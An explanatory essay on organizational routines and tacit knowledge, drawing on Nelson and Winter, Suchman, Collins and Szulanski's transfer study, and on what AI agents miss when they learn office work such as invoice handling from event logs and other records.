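# Learning organizational routines from records, and the tacit knowledge that gets lost

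## What routines, tacit knowledge and work records are

An organizational routine is a repeated pattern of interdependent actions that several people carry out to get recurring work done, such as paying suppliers or hiring staff. Routines leave traces in software and on paper, and companies now use those traces to train or instruct AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Long before that, firms tried to copy routines from one site to another, but they often transferred the visible procedure without the knowledge that made it work, especially how to handle cases that didn't fit the procedure.

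A hypothetical accounts office receives 1,000 invoices a month. Software compares each invoice with its purchase order, the document in which one of the company's buyers ordered the goods at an agreed price. The two match for 940 invoices, and the clerk pays them. For the other 60, the clerk phones the buyer, then pays 40 and holds 20. One supplier has billed $1,150 on an order for $1,000, and the clerk pays because the buyer remembers agreeing to an extra $150 for rush delivery. Another supplier has billed the same excess, but the buyer has never heard of it, so the clerk holds the invoice.

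The office's software keeps an event log, a table that stores each step of a case with its time and, usually, who did it. For the rush delivery the log has three rows:

| Invoice | Time | Step | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4417 | 09:12 | Invoice received | System |
| 4417 | 09:12 | Amount differs from purchase order by $150 | System |
| 4417 | 09:31 | Payment approved | Clerk |

The log has no row for the call, which took up most of the nineteen minutes between the second and third rows. The other supplier's rows look the same except for the last, which reads "Payment held". So an analyst who has only the log sees the same kind of mismatch lead to opposite decisions. If nothing else in the log (the supplier, the amount, the time of year) separates the 40 from the 20, the analyst's best rule for a mismatch is to pay. That rule agrees with the clerk on 980 invoices out of 1,000, but it pays all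 20 that the clerk would have held.

A record is any stored trace of work, such as an event log, a screen recording, a ticket, a chat, an email or a written procedure. An exception is a case that the usual procedure does not handle correctly, and exception handling means noticing such a case and doing what it needs instead. In the accounts office, the usual procedure is to match and pay, and the 60 mismatches are the exceptions that the software catches. It may miss others. For example, an invoice can match its order exactly even though the buyer has sent the goods back, and only somebody who knows about the return will notice the problem.

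### Which part of a routine a log samples

Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, made routines the centre of a theory of how firms behave. They used the word loosely, for anything from one person's skill to the repeated activity of a whole organization. They argued that organizations "remember by doing". Files and manuals matter too, but most of a firm's working knowledge is held by people who each know their own job and keep that knowledge fresh by doing it.

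On this account, knowing a job includes knowing which message calls for which task, as well as how to perform the tasks. Nelson and Winter counted many things as messages, including a draft landing on a desk, the clock, a hand signal to a crane operator and the note of panic in a colleague's request. The hand signal is useless unless the operator can read it, so each person's knowledge is of little use without the other's. Similarly, the clerk in the accounts office has to know that the mismatch flag means "phone the buyer", and the buyer has to understand from a short question what the clerk needs to hear. The arrangement can run without anyone being able to describe all of it. Nelson and Winter also held that a complete written account of an organization's methods cannot exist, because so much of what its members know is tacit. They argued this largely from everyday observation and an analogy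 with individual skill, so it is better treated as a well-developed hypothesis than as a finding.

In *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, Feldman and Pentland (2003) defined a routine as a "repetitive, recognizable pattern of interdependent actions" involving several actors. They distinguished two aspects of a routine, using terms from the sociologist Bruno Latour. The ostensive aspect is the routine as people conceive it, such as their general idea of how their company pays invoices. The performative aspect is the routine as particular people carry it out at a particular place and time, as when a clerk phoned about invoice 4417 on Tuesday, got an answer and paid it. The two aspects depend on each other, because people need the general idea to recognize Tuesday's actions as an instance of the routine, and there would be no routine to have an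 idea of if nobody carried it out.

Documents about a routine are also distinct from the routine itself. Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, in *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, describe a long-standing confusion in which researchers took the written procedure for the routine. Suppose the office manual tells the clerk to hold every mismatched invoice until the supplier sends a corrected one. Then the clerk breaks this rule 40 times a month, and the office depends on it, because otherwise 40 suppliers would wait for money the company owes them. Nelson and Winter had noticed the same gap between written rules and practice. They observed that in an office that nominally works from nine to five, little may get done before 9:30 or after 4:45. Everyone has adjusted to this, and if a few people suddenly returned to the official hours, they could do more harm than good.

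The participants also don't all have the same idea of the routine. In *The Replication Dilemma Unravelled*, a three-year study of an electronics company moving production routines between sites, D'Adderio stresses that the ostensive aspect is distributed unevenly among people with different information and preferences. The buyer may see the clerk's calls as a nuisance and think accounts should sort out the problems itself, while the clerk may see them as the only real check on what the company pays.

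An event log samples performances of a routine and doesn't record anyone's idea of it. The manual is evidence mainly of what somebody once wanted to happen, so an advantage of the log is that anyone can use it to count the 40 payments that went against the manual. But the log covers only actions that passed through the software, so it includes all 1,000 invoices and none of the 60 calls.

A good paper trail can hold a lot of information. The University of Kent's *Vignette 1*, drawn from fieldwork by Anderson, Hughes and Sharrock, describes a catering firm where each person who handled an invoice stamped, initialled, signed or coded it, so that a colleague could take in its history almost at a glance. The staff also sat close enough to oversee and overhear one another's work, and stamps do not record what people overhear.

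A less obvious difficulty is that people make records for a purpose. Suchman (1983), in *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, tape-recorded the staff of a real accounting office in a large corporation in the summer of 1979. The office had a seven-step procedure for matching a purchase order, a receiving document and an invoice before paying. A past-due invoice arrived for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The purchase order was missing from the files. The receiving document showed that all eight items had come, but the file of paid invoices covered only items 3 and 8. Six items seemed unpaid, yet the supplier maintained that this invoice would complete the order.

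The clerk and a supervisor worked it out by talking and leafing through folders. The clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was the second page of a two-page invoice, and that the tax on it did not fit item 8 alone. So the missing first page must have listed items 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the company had already paid for them. The supervisor told the clerk to phone the supplier and offer to pay for items 6 and 7 in return for a copy of the missing page.

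In such cases, Suchman found, the staff paid as though the record were complete and filled in the documents afterwards. Suchman added that this is not faking. The office had to be able to show an auditor that it owed the money and had paid it in an orderly way, and assembling the file to prove it was part of the job. Someone who opened the finished file would presumably find matching documents and little sign of the search. This is one episode from one office, and Suchman offered it as suggestive. Still, it means a record may look more like the official procedure than the work did, and the cases that took the most thought may end up looking ordinary.

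Fikes and Henderson (1980), computer scientists at the same Xerox laboratory, had already reached a similar view. They argued that a worker carrying out an office procedure is doing a different kind of thing from a computer executing one, because the worker often has to plan and solve problems in the particular situation to find out what to do.

A log can also become outdated. Feldman and colleagues emphasize that routines change through being performed. People repair a routine when it gives a bad result and extend it when they see an opportunity. Last year's log may therefore be a good sample of a routine that the office no longer follows. Feldman has since proposed the verbs "performing" and "patterning" in place of the two aspects, to stress that the pattern is always being made.

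### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their work but have not put into words, or cannot. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a scientist and philosopher. Nelson and Winter took his remark "We know more than we can tell" as a starting point. Polanyi's example was the swimmer, who stays afloat by keeping some air in the lungs when breathing out and taking in more than usual when breathing in. Swimmers do this reliably, though most don't know they do it.

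Polanyi also described a new imported machine for blowing electric lamp bulbs, which he watched in Hungary go a whole year without producing one flawless bulb while an identical machine ran successfully in Germany. This is an anecdote, and a difference in the glass or gas could explain the failure as well as missing know-how could. But the two explanations are related, because skilled people rely on conditions they have never had reason to notice, so they cannot warn anyone about them.

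Nelson and Winter identified three obstacles to putting a skill into words. The first is that a skill can depend on conditions people take for granted. The accounts clerk relies on buyers who pick up the phone, but would hardly think to write this down as a condition of paying invoices correctly. The second is speed. When the clerk hears a hesitation in the buyer's voice, the clerk asks another question at once, faster than anyone could narrate. The third is that language is bad at conveying all the details and the pattern they form at the same time, so an attempt to write down everything produces a text nobody can follow.

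They also made a point that matters more for office work than any of these: knowledge usually goes unstated because putting it into words takes more effort than anyone will make, whether or not it could be done in principle. When the stakes are high, people can explain much more than they usually do. For example, people with no pilot's training have landed small planes on radioed instructions. In the accounts office, little depends on any single decision and a note about it takes a minute, so the clerk moves on to the next invoice without writing one.

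In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps people from stating it. This division helps determine what a record could contain.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or the person who knows does not realize what the other person needs to be told. Collins first studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, and now thinks that much of what they could pick up only from one another was of this kind. The office example would be a clerk who knows that one supplier always bills freight separately, so that a mismatch of about the cost of freight is harmless. Nobody has asked, so the clerk has never said it. A record could contain all such knowledge, at least a piece at a time. (The buyer's answer on the phone is strictly not tacit at all. The buyer put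 it into words, and nobody stored them. What may be tacit is the clerk's grasp of whom to call and how far to believe the answer.)

Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to ride a bicycle. In an office, it includes the ability to type quickly on a number pad or spot two swapped digits in a column of figures. Collins holds that science could in principle make this knowledge explicit too. A screen recording captures the keystrokes and pauses but not what the worker's eyes were doing. Much of this loss is harmless for a software agent, which has no fingers to train, but losing the trained eye matters because an agent that takes over the job still has to find the swapped digits.

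Collective tacit knowledge depends on the life of a group. Collins's example is the master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. In the accounts office, the equivalent is knowing how large an overcharge to let pass from a supplier who helped out during a shortage, or when holding a payment would be an insult. The 40 payments and 20 holds may include such judgements, but a record does not contain the standard behind them, which changes with the group's relations with its suppliers. Collins says that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee".

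The third kind is the disputed one. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins conflates "collective" with "social", because evidence that people interact with one another does not establish a further fact about the group as a whole. The dispute matters in practice. If the clerk's sense of an acceptable overcharge is only what one person has absorbed from dealings with colleagues, a full enough record of those dealings might capture more of it than Collins would allow. Language models complicate the matter further. A model trained on a large share of what people have written has probably learned many of the wider society's conventions about suppliers and debts, but it has had no chance to learn this office's.

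Collins also insists that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who lacks them, which makes any real task hard to classify. A new clerk who keeps getting the mismatches wrong cannot tell whether they lack a fact nobody mentioned, which they could learn by asking the right question, or a sense of proportion that takes a year to acquire.

### How an agent learns from records

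An agent can take over a routine from records in two ways, and a company can combine them.

In the first approach, training changes the model. A language model is a very large set of numbers that determine what it produces for a given input. Training shows it recorded situations and what the person did in each, and adjusts the numbers to make the recorded action a more likely output. Behavior cloning is the simplest version of this. After enough examples, the model tends to do what the clerk did, but no one has written down a rule or can simply read one from the model's numbers.

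In the second, the model stays the same. A person or program works out the steps from the records and writes them up as instructions, which the agent loads whenever it has that kind of task. The instructions, often called a skill file, may include code. People can read them, dispute them and correct individual lines.

Both methods fail in the same way when applied to the accounts log. The log shows two possible actions after a mismatch, pay and hold, but not phoning the buyer. A model trained on the log therefore learns to choose between paying and holding, with a lean towards paying, and instructions drawn from the log offer the same choice. More months of the same log would only make the two-thirds estimate more precise. The agent lacks both a piece of information, that the buyer agreed to the rush delivery, and an action, asking the buyer. An agent with access to email or a phone line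 could ask if it had a reason to.

The methods differ in how easily somebody notices the problem. Anyone from the accounts office who read the instruction "Pay about two out of three mismatched invoices" would object that it was absurd and mention the calls. A trained model can contain the same regularity in its numbers, with no written instruction for anyone to object to.

Before an agent uses a routine in a new setting, the work has to be recorded, the routine extracted from the record, and the result passed to the agent. Knowledge can be lost at every step. The record leaves out the phone call. Whoever extracts the routine may treat the 60 unusual cases as noise around the 940 regular ones. (With training, the extracted routine is never written out as text and exists only in the model's weights.) The agent may then follow the steps it has without noticing that a case needs different ones.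 The company may also set the agent to work in a second office, where the buyers are in another time zone and nobody answers the phone.

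## Judging in advance how hard a routine is to transfer

A company can estimate some of these losses before it builds an agent by drawing on research into why firms struggle to copy their own routines. In *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, Szulanski (1996) reported that he often found one unit performing twice as well as an otherwise comparable one, and that he had seen gaps of ten to one. He found these gaps even though units of the same company have few legal reasons to keep secrets from each other, which should make copying easy. INSEAD's *Breaking Down Barriers to Knowledge Transfer* quotes William Buehler, then a senior vice president at Xerox, on the same problem: "You can see a high-performance factory or office, but it just doesn't spread."

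### Not knowing why a routine works

Causal ambiguity is uncertainty about which features of a routine produce its results. *Uncertain Imitability* (Lippman and Rumelt, 1982) uses it to explain how some firms stay more profitable than rivals that want to copy them. In the paper's model, firms enter an industry one after another, and no entrant can know beforehand how efficient its process will be.

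In an invented example, entry costs $1 million. One entrant in four ends up with a process that earns $4 million, and the other three earn nothing and close. On average an entrant gets back the $1 million it paid, so nobody else has a reason to enter, but every firm still in business has earned four times its outlay. Lippman and Rumelt showed that such differences can last even when every firm is too small to influence prices and large firms have no cost advantage. Their paper appeared in the same year as Nelson and Winter's book. Both were written for economists but had little effect on them, as Klein (2012) notes in *Why Do Firms Differ?*, and instead became founding works of research on business strategy.

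Szulanski, who borrowed the idea of causal ambiguity for his own study, defines it strictly. It is present when nobody can determine, even afterwards, exactly why a copy of a routine succeeded or failed.

Ambrosini and Bowman, in *The impact of causal ambiguity on competitive advantage and rent appropriation*, divide causal ambiguity into linkage ambiguity and characteristic ambiguity. Roughly, linkage ambiguity means people don't know which resource produces the result, and characteristic ambiguity means they know which resource it is but can't say what it consists of. Suppose the accounts office rarely overpays anyone. Head office may not know whether this is because of the phone calls, the long-serving buyers or unusually honest suppliers. Or it may know that the calls prevent overpayment but not know what a good call sounds like.

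The person copying a routine can also misjudge how ambiguous it is. *Causal Ambiguity, Complexity, and Capability-Based Advantage*, which models imitation as learning by observation, distinguishes a strategy's actual ambiguity from the ambiguity an imitator perceives. The analyst with the invoice log risks perceiving too little, because the rule "pay everything" matches the clerk's decisions so often that the analyst may think the routine is understood.

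### Szulanski's survey

More than 60 companies showed interest in Szulanski's study, and eight took part in the main survey, including Chevron, EDS, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. They supplied data on 122 transfers of 38 practices, such as software development procedures and a costing method. He told them to leave out anything one person could do alone, so the practices he studied were close to routines. For each transfer, he sent one questionnaire to the source unit, one to the recipient and one to a third party. He got back 271, or 61 percent, with 110 from sources, 101 from recipients and 60 from third parties.

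He divided a transfer into four stages. Initiation lasts until the decision to transfer. Implementation runs from that decision to the first day of use, and ramp-up runs from then until results are satisfactory. Integration follows, as the practice becomes ordinary.

Cost is a poor measure of how difficult a transfer was, because nobody knows what the transfer would have cost without the trouble. Szulanski instead measured "eventfulness", the extent to which a transfer caused problems that were worth remarking on and that people had to solve by improvising. He used five scales. One covered the outcome in terms of delays, overspending and a dissatisfied recipient. The other four covered the problems of each stage, with statements saying, for example, that the recipient knew what questions to ask or that temporary workarounds had become habits. For most statements, respondents chose one of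 five answers from "Yes!" to "No!".

He then tested nine possible causes with canonical correlation, a method for relating one group of variables to another. It forms a weighted sum of the nine causes, *u* = *a*₁*x*₁ + … + *a*₉*x*₉, and a weighted sum of the five difficulty scales, *v* = *b*₁*y*₁ + … + *b*₅*y*₅, using the weights that maximize the correlation between *u* and *v*. All the variables are in standard units, so the weights are directly comparable. The correlation was 0.87, so the two sums share about 75 percent of their variance.

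| Possible cause of difficulty | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | It cannot recognize the value of the new knowledge, take it in and apply it | 0.53 |
| Causal ambiguity | People do not know why the practice works | 0.34 |
| Arduous relationship | Source and recipient are distant and find it hard to communicate | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | It sees little benefit in the transfer | 0.18 |
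| Barren context | The organization around the transfer gives it little support | 0.10 |
| Unproven knowledge | The practice has no firm record of success | 0.09 |
| Source lacks perceived reliability | The recipient does not trust its expertise or motives | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | It sees little benefit in helping | 0.05 |
| Recipient lacks retentive capacity | It has trouble making new practices permanent | −0.25 |

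The three largest weights belong to knowledge factors, if we follow Szulanski and count the relationship between units as one, since knowledge passes through it. Managers usually blamed failed transfers on jealousy, turf protection and the "not invented here" attitude. Szulanski therefore advised companies to put less effort into incentives and more into helping units learn, bringing them closer together and understanding their own practices.

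Among the measures of difficulty, integration had the largest weight, 0.44, while ramp-up had only 0.07. In this analysis, hard transfers differed from easier ones mainly in whether the practice became established, and hardly at all in the problems of the first weeks.

The negative weight for retentive capacity surprised Szulanski. It implies that transfers were easier for units that were worse at making practices permanent. His respondents answered four to eight months after first use, and he suggests that by then the scale partly measured how firmly a unit held on to the old practice it had to unlearn.

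Many respondents skipped the questions on outcomes, so the main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires. When Szulanski dropped the outcome scale, he could use 142 questionnaires. The correlation was then 0.84, and the top three causes stayed in the same order. The smaller weights changed, and he thought the sample was too small to estimate them precisely. He also warned that the data show only correlations and include very few abandoned transfers.

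The same people also rated both the causes and the difficulty, so somebody who remembers a miserable transfer may well rate the recipient as incompetent. Some of the questions nearly repeat each other. The scale for implementation problems covers whether the recipient knew how to recognize its own requirements, and the scale for absorptive capacity covers whether it had the necessary skills. Part of the 0.53 may therefore come from counting one opinion as both a cause and a difficulty. The survey is good evidence about which three things to look at first, but it gives little support to any formula for turning them into a score.

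### Lasers, warheads and cars

Three cases show what a survey cannot, namely what exactly was missing and how anyone found it.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed seven British laboratories that were building a new gas laser, and traced the technique back to its North American sources. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970. It was small and fairly cheap, and anybody who had built one before could build the simpler version in a few days. Although there was a considerable literature on the laser by the time of the study, nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, and several had tried.

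The records included circuit diagrams, which show how parts connect but not how far apart they are. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that a builder with only the diagram would naturally stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (its resistance to changes in current) was too high for the laser to work. A builder who had visited a working laboratory would have copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, without needing to know what the frame was for.

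Laboratories could also pass on too much information. One source supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. A British laboratory found this impossible, and Collins estimated the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American laboratory had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

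The laboratories got what they were missing through visits, phone calls and people changing jobs, and often had to go back after a first attempt failed. The source laboratories could not have told them everything, because they did not fully understand the laser either. One experienced builder noticed that another laboratory's laser depended on its transformer's inductance, which people at the time thought insignificant. The number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on its existing expertise, or absorptive capacity.

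Collins's evidence on motivation, though, conflicts with Szulanski's. The British universities saw one another as competitors. They let visitors in and answered questions, but volunteered little. One scientist admitted telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some US nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, planned to make it for the first time since the 1980s to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that by then NNSA had few records of the process, almost all the experts had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

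NNSA's staff reconstructed the process from historical records and built a new factory, but in March 2007 they found problems in the final batches. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* relays the explanation from a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal. The new process made a purer material, but the warhead needed an impurity that the old process had left in and nobody had listed as a requirement. Engineers found this out by making bad material and tracing the fault, and then changed the process to restore the impurity. Interviewing the retired experts might not have helped, because they do not seem to have known that the impurity mattered.

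In a reply that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduced in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied having forgotten how to make Fogbank. It said that starting any complex production line from scratch brings such problems, and that the retirements had made them worse. The agency's account is closer to GAO's than it sounds, because people can follow a recipe faithfully and still get the wrong material if the old factory did something useful by accident and the recipe leaves it out.

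The auditors mostly blamed management. NNSA had judged the difficulty correctly in 2000, when it listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks and planned to open the new factory early, practise in the pilot plant and develop a substitute material. But it opened the factory about a year late, did less pilot-plant work than planned because the money went elsewhere, and put off the substitute because it had made Fogbank before. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again". The first refurbished warhead came a year late, and the problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million for the substitute and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby. More practice runs might have exposed the impurity in time to deal with it.

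General Motors partly owned a working example of Toyota's routines, which was better than having records of them. In 1984, GM and Toyota opened a joint car plant called NUMMI in Fremont, California, in a factory that GM had closed two years earlier. Toyota managed production. Many of the workers came from the old factory, which had been notorious for poor quality and absenteeism, but they were soon building cars about as well as workers at Toyota's plants in Japan. The quality of the workforce therefore could not explain the old factory's poor results.

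GM's managers could work at NUMMI, walk around it and ask questions. They saw the cord that any worker could pull to stop the line, the sheets that set out each job, and the parts arriving in small batches. But GM struggled for years to get similar results in its other plants. According to later accounts by people involved, the visitors had looked at the assembly line and missed what it depended on: supervisors who came to help when somebody pulled the cord, engineers and suppliers who then removed the cause of the fault, and workers who trusted that they would not get into trouble for stopping the line. GM learned this largely by installing the visible parts in other plants and seeing little improvement.

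This is weaker evidence than the laser study. It rests on recollection, and GM's plants also differed in equipment, products and union relations, so nobody can single out one missing piece as Collins could with the wire. Szulanski mentions GM only in passing, for its "great difficulty" in moving manufacturing practices between divisions, and does not discuss NUMMI. Still, the case suggests that observing a routine can miss an important part of it. An agent or a manager could have learned when to pull the cord from a recording of the NUMMI line, which would have shown the cord and how often workers pulled it, but most of the response to a pull happened elsewhere.

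### When the recipient is an AI agent

Szulanski's recipients were groups of people, and an agent differs from them on almost every factor he tested.

A language model agent starts with an advantage in absorptive capacity, which depends largely on what a recipient already knows. It knows what a purchase order is and why a supplier might charge extra for rush delivery. But Szulanski's scale also covers whether people in the recipient unit know who can help with problems and whether they have a clear division of responsibilities. For the invoice routine, those facts are specific to this office, and an agent has them only if somebody supplies them. Broad knowledge can hide this gap. A new clerk who doesn't know what to do with a mismatch will ask, but an agent that knows what companies generally do may hold all 60. That policy is sensible in many companies, but here it would leave 40 suppliers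 waiting for their money.

Causal ambiguity is mainly a property of the routine, so changing the recipient does not remove it. An agent can read far more records than a person can, which helps when the answer is spread across them. It might notice that one supplier's mismatches always come to about the cost of freight. But reading more records cannot reveal the effect of a condition that never varied. If every old batch of Fogbank contained the impurity, comparing old batches could not show that it mattered. Likewise, if buyers always answered the phone, the accounts office's logs cannot show what happens to the routine when they stop.

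An agent is worst off in its relationship with the source. The laser builders could phone a laboratory again after a failed attempt, but an agent can do the same only if the company gives it a channel, a named person to contact and permission to take up that person's time. It may then have some advantages over a colleague, since embarrassment won't keep it from asking basic questions and it can send them in writing at any hour. But people have limited time to answer. The British laboratory that helped most of the others became harder to reach as enquiries piled up, and one of the laser's inventors told Collins that requests to lecture and appear at conferences had halted his development work for a year. An agent that asks about all 60 mismatches every month could wear out a buyer's patience much faster than a clerk who has learned which ones need a call.

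An agent has no pride of ownership, so it will not reject a method because somebody else invented it, but the people around it can. If the buyers dislike the system, they may answer its messages late or not at all. The motivation problem is then in the recipient's relationship with the buyers rather than in the recipient itself.

The source's motivation deserves much more attention than its weight of 0.05 would give it. In the transfers Szulanski studied, the source was usually another unit that went on doing its own work afterwards, whereas a clerk who explains the invoice routine to an agent may be helping to abolish the clerk's own job. The competing laser laboratories are probably a closer comparison. People there answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing else, so a learner who has never done the job would miss whatever they didn't know to ask about.

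The remaining factors matter less, though one takes a new form with software. INSEAD describes Xerox's failed attempt to spread sales practices across its European units from a blueprint that combined practices nobody had tested or used together. Szulanski advised getting a working template running in pilot units first. Software that extracts a procedure from a log can produce the same kind of blueprint by taking the fastest version of each step from different cases, so that the whole procedure has no record of success even though each step does. Retention is easy for an agent that loads the same written instructions every time, but the agent will also retain any mistakes in them.

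Szulanski's measure of difficulty also stops working, because it counts problems that participants notice and have to solve. If the agent pays the 20 invoices that the clerk would have held, nobody notices a problem or has to improvise, and the project finishes on time and on budget, so his scales would rate the transfer as easy. The laser builders, by contrast, knew they had failed because their laser did not work. Anyone rating a routine for an agent therefore has to ask how visible a failure would be. This matters much less when the recipients are people who care whether the new practice works.

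### A checklist for rating a routine

The questions below adapt items from Szulanski's questionnaire and add points from the three cases and the invoice example. It is best to ask three people separately: someone who does the work, someone who will be responsible for the agent, and someone who depends on the result. Szulanski similarly asked three parties about each transfer. If their answers to a question differ, at least one of the three people doesn't know how the routine works.

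| Question | Sign that transfer will be hard | The invoice routine |
|---|---|---|
| When the routine fails, can people say why? | They fix the case but cannot name the cause | The clerk can explain most decisions if somebody asks |
| Do the written instructions match what people do? | People ignore them and the results are good | The manual says to hold all 60 mismatches, and the clerk pays 40 |
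| Has this exact routine worked elsewhere, or with other staff? | It has one site and one team, or exists only on paper | One office and one clerk |
| Which conditions have never changed? | Nobody can think of any | Buyers always answer the phone |
| What would a competent outsider not know? | A long list of local facts, which changes often | Whom to call, and which suppliers bill freight separately |
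| Can the agent reach someone who knows, after the handover as well? | The experts are leaving or have no time | Only if it has email or a phone line and the buyers agree |
| Do the people who know gain or lose by helping? | They expect to lose their jobs | The clerk may |
| Who would notice a wrong result, and how soon? | The only person who notices benefits from it | A supplier who gets $150 too much may never mention it |

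The answers do not add up to a score. Good answers to the seven questions would not have prevented the Fogbank failure, because the problem there was a condition nobody had thought to list. For the invoice routine, most of the bad answers are fairly easy to fix. Somebody can write down the local facts, give the agent a way to reach the buyers, and tell the clerk honestly what will happen to the job. The problem in the last row is harder to fix, since the office would have to look for mistakes that no one will report.

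## Choosing the records and finding what they leave out

The accounts office already knows that its log leaves out the phone calls, because the clerk mentioned them. A company that starts from the records alone has no such hint. Before it builds anything, it has to decide which records to collect and find out which decisions they don't explain.

### Four kinds of record

Companies mostly draw on event logs, screen and keystroke recordings, chat and ticket archives, and standard operating procedures (SOPs), which are written instructions for a routine.

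| Record | One entry | Who makes it, and why | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | A case number, a step, a time and usually a name | Software, to process the case and let auditors trace it | Calls, reasons, what people did while a case waited, decisions not to act |
| Screen and keystroke recording | A click, a keystroke or an image of the screen, with a time | Monitoring software, to capture how somebody works | Speech, glances, paper, reasons |
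| Chat or ticket archive | A message or request, with its author and time | Staff, to get something from a colleague | Whatever both people already knew, and cases nobody needed to discuss |
| SOP | An instruction for a type of case | A manager or specialist, to train staff and satisfy auditors | Every actual case, and most exceptions |

The event log for invoice 4417 would look the same if the clerk had spent the nineteen minutes before the approval on another invoice or on a break. It also doesn't record decisions not to act. If the clerk suspects that a matching invoice is a duplicate, checks, and then pays it, the log shows an ordinary payment. Some systems keep a more detailed audit log of every change to the database. The *World of Workflows* benchmark uses such logs to show agents the side effects of their actions, but they too cover only what happens in the software.

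A screen recording narrows down what happened. It might show the clerk opening the purchase order, scrolling to the buyer's name and looking up an extension, after which nothing moves on the screen for eleven minutes. An analyst could guess that the clerk made a call, but not what the buyer said. One invoice can also produce hundreds of mouse movements, which somebody has to reduce to steps such as "look up buyer". Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford have done this with software.

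Chats and tickets are the most likely of the four to contain a reason, since people often have to explain themselves to get help. But people explain only what the other person doesn't know. If the buyer types "Yes, same as in March, go ahead", the analyst still has to find out what happened in March. Chats and tickets also overrepresent hard invoices, because people rarely message one another about the easy ones that make up most of the log. Someone who read only the chats might think that most of the office's invoices were in dispute.

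An SOP is worth collecting even though it contains no cases. It may be the only record that gives the purpose of a step, and an analyst needs the official procedure to notice departures from it.

The records are more useful together. An email in which the buyer confirms the rush charge gives the reason missing from the log, as long as somebody can match it to invoice 4417. If the email doesn't mention the number, software has to match on the supplier, the amount and the date, and will sometimes pick the wrong invoice. It therefore makes sense to start from the decisions the agent will face, such as whether to pay or hold, and ask where the reasons for each would be recorded, if anywhere. Companies that start from whatever is easiest to export will usually end up with the event log, which contains less about reasons than the other three kinds of record, except perhaps the screen recording.

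### Why records are not neutral samples

People leave things out of records for reasons that persist from month to month, so collecting more records won't fill the gaps as it would if the gaps were random.

In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), the sociologist Harold Garfinkel describes trying to use the files of a psychiatric outpatient clinic at UCLA to learn how it chose which applicants to treat. The files nearly always recorded a patient's sex and usually their age, but recorded an occupation in only about a third of cases. They also left out much of what happened between applicants and staff.

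Garfinkel and his collaborator Egon Bittner argued that the clinic kept bad records for good organizational reasons, not out of carelessness. Filling in forms took time from patients, and the staff could not know which items some future researcher would want. A superior could also later use a full account of what a clinician did against the clinician. So the staff recorded what they might need to show that the clinic had dealt properly with a patient. Garfinkel compared the result to the record of a contract, as opposed to an actuarial record from which a stranger could work out what had happened. The notes were brief and full of hints, and made sense to colleagues who already knew the patient and the clinic.

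The researchers' own coders ran into this problem when they read the folders to fill in a standard sheet on each patient's path through the clinic. Garfinkel found that to make sense of the notes, they relied on what they already knew about how the clinic worked, which was what the coding was supposed to establish. A language model reading a company's tickets also relies on background knowledge, but that knowledge comes mostly from other organizations, so the model can turn a cryptic note into a plausible account of the wrong procedure.

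Garfinkel studied one clinic that used paper folders, and his argument applies only partly to software. Nobody writes a timestamp with a future inspector in mind, but people still choose when to press the button that creates it and what to enter in the box next to it. Garfinkel's argument seems to apply to those choices about as well as it did to paper. It also agrees with what Suchman saw in the accounting office, where staff completed the file after they had settled the problem.

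Researchers in process mining, which reconstructs processes from event logs, have catalogued more mundane faults. *Wanna Improve Process Mining Results?* (Bose, Mans and van der Aalst, 2013) sorts them into missing, incorrect, imprecise and irrelevant data. *Event Log Imperfection Patterns for Process Mining* (Suriadi and colleagues, 2017) describes eleven recurring patterns. In one, a person completes several steps and enters them on a single form, and the software records the time the form was saved as the time of every step. The log then contains every step but not their order. If the accounts clerk made calls all morning and entered the decisions at four o'clock, the log would show a burst of quick approvals and no sign of the thought behind them.

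In another pattern, one label covers different actions. "Payment approved" in the invoice log can mean that the amounts matched or that the buyer vouched for the difference. An analyst can split the label by checking whether a mismatch came before it. This kind of cleaning works when the data records the distinction elsewhere, but it can't recover a phone call that nobody logged.

Logs can help an analyst find workarounds, which are deliberate departures from the official procedure to get the work done. The usual method is to compare each case with the procedure and list those with departures that suggest a workaround, such as skipping a step or changing information after the fact. In *A Process Mining-Based Analysis of Business Process Work-Arounds*, Outmazgin and Soffer (2016) looked in five real processes for six types of workaround they had already found in practice. They could detect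 four of the types. The other two left no trace in a log, as expected when people do the work one way and report it another.

Van der Waal and colleagues (2022) took a similar approach in *The SWORD Is Mightier Than the Interview*, listing 22 patterns that may indicate a workaround. They tested three on hospital data, and two revealed actual workarounds. The title slightly overstates the method's advantage over interviews, because the software only finds suspicious cases, and a person who knows the work has to judge them.

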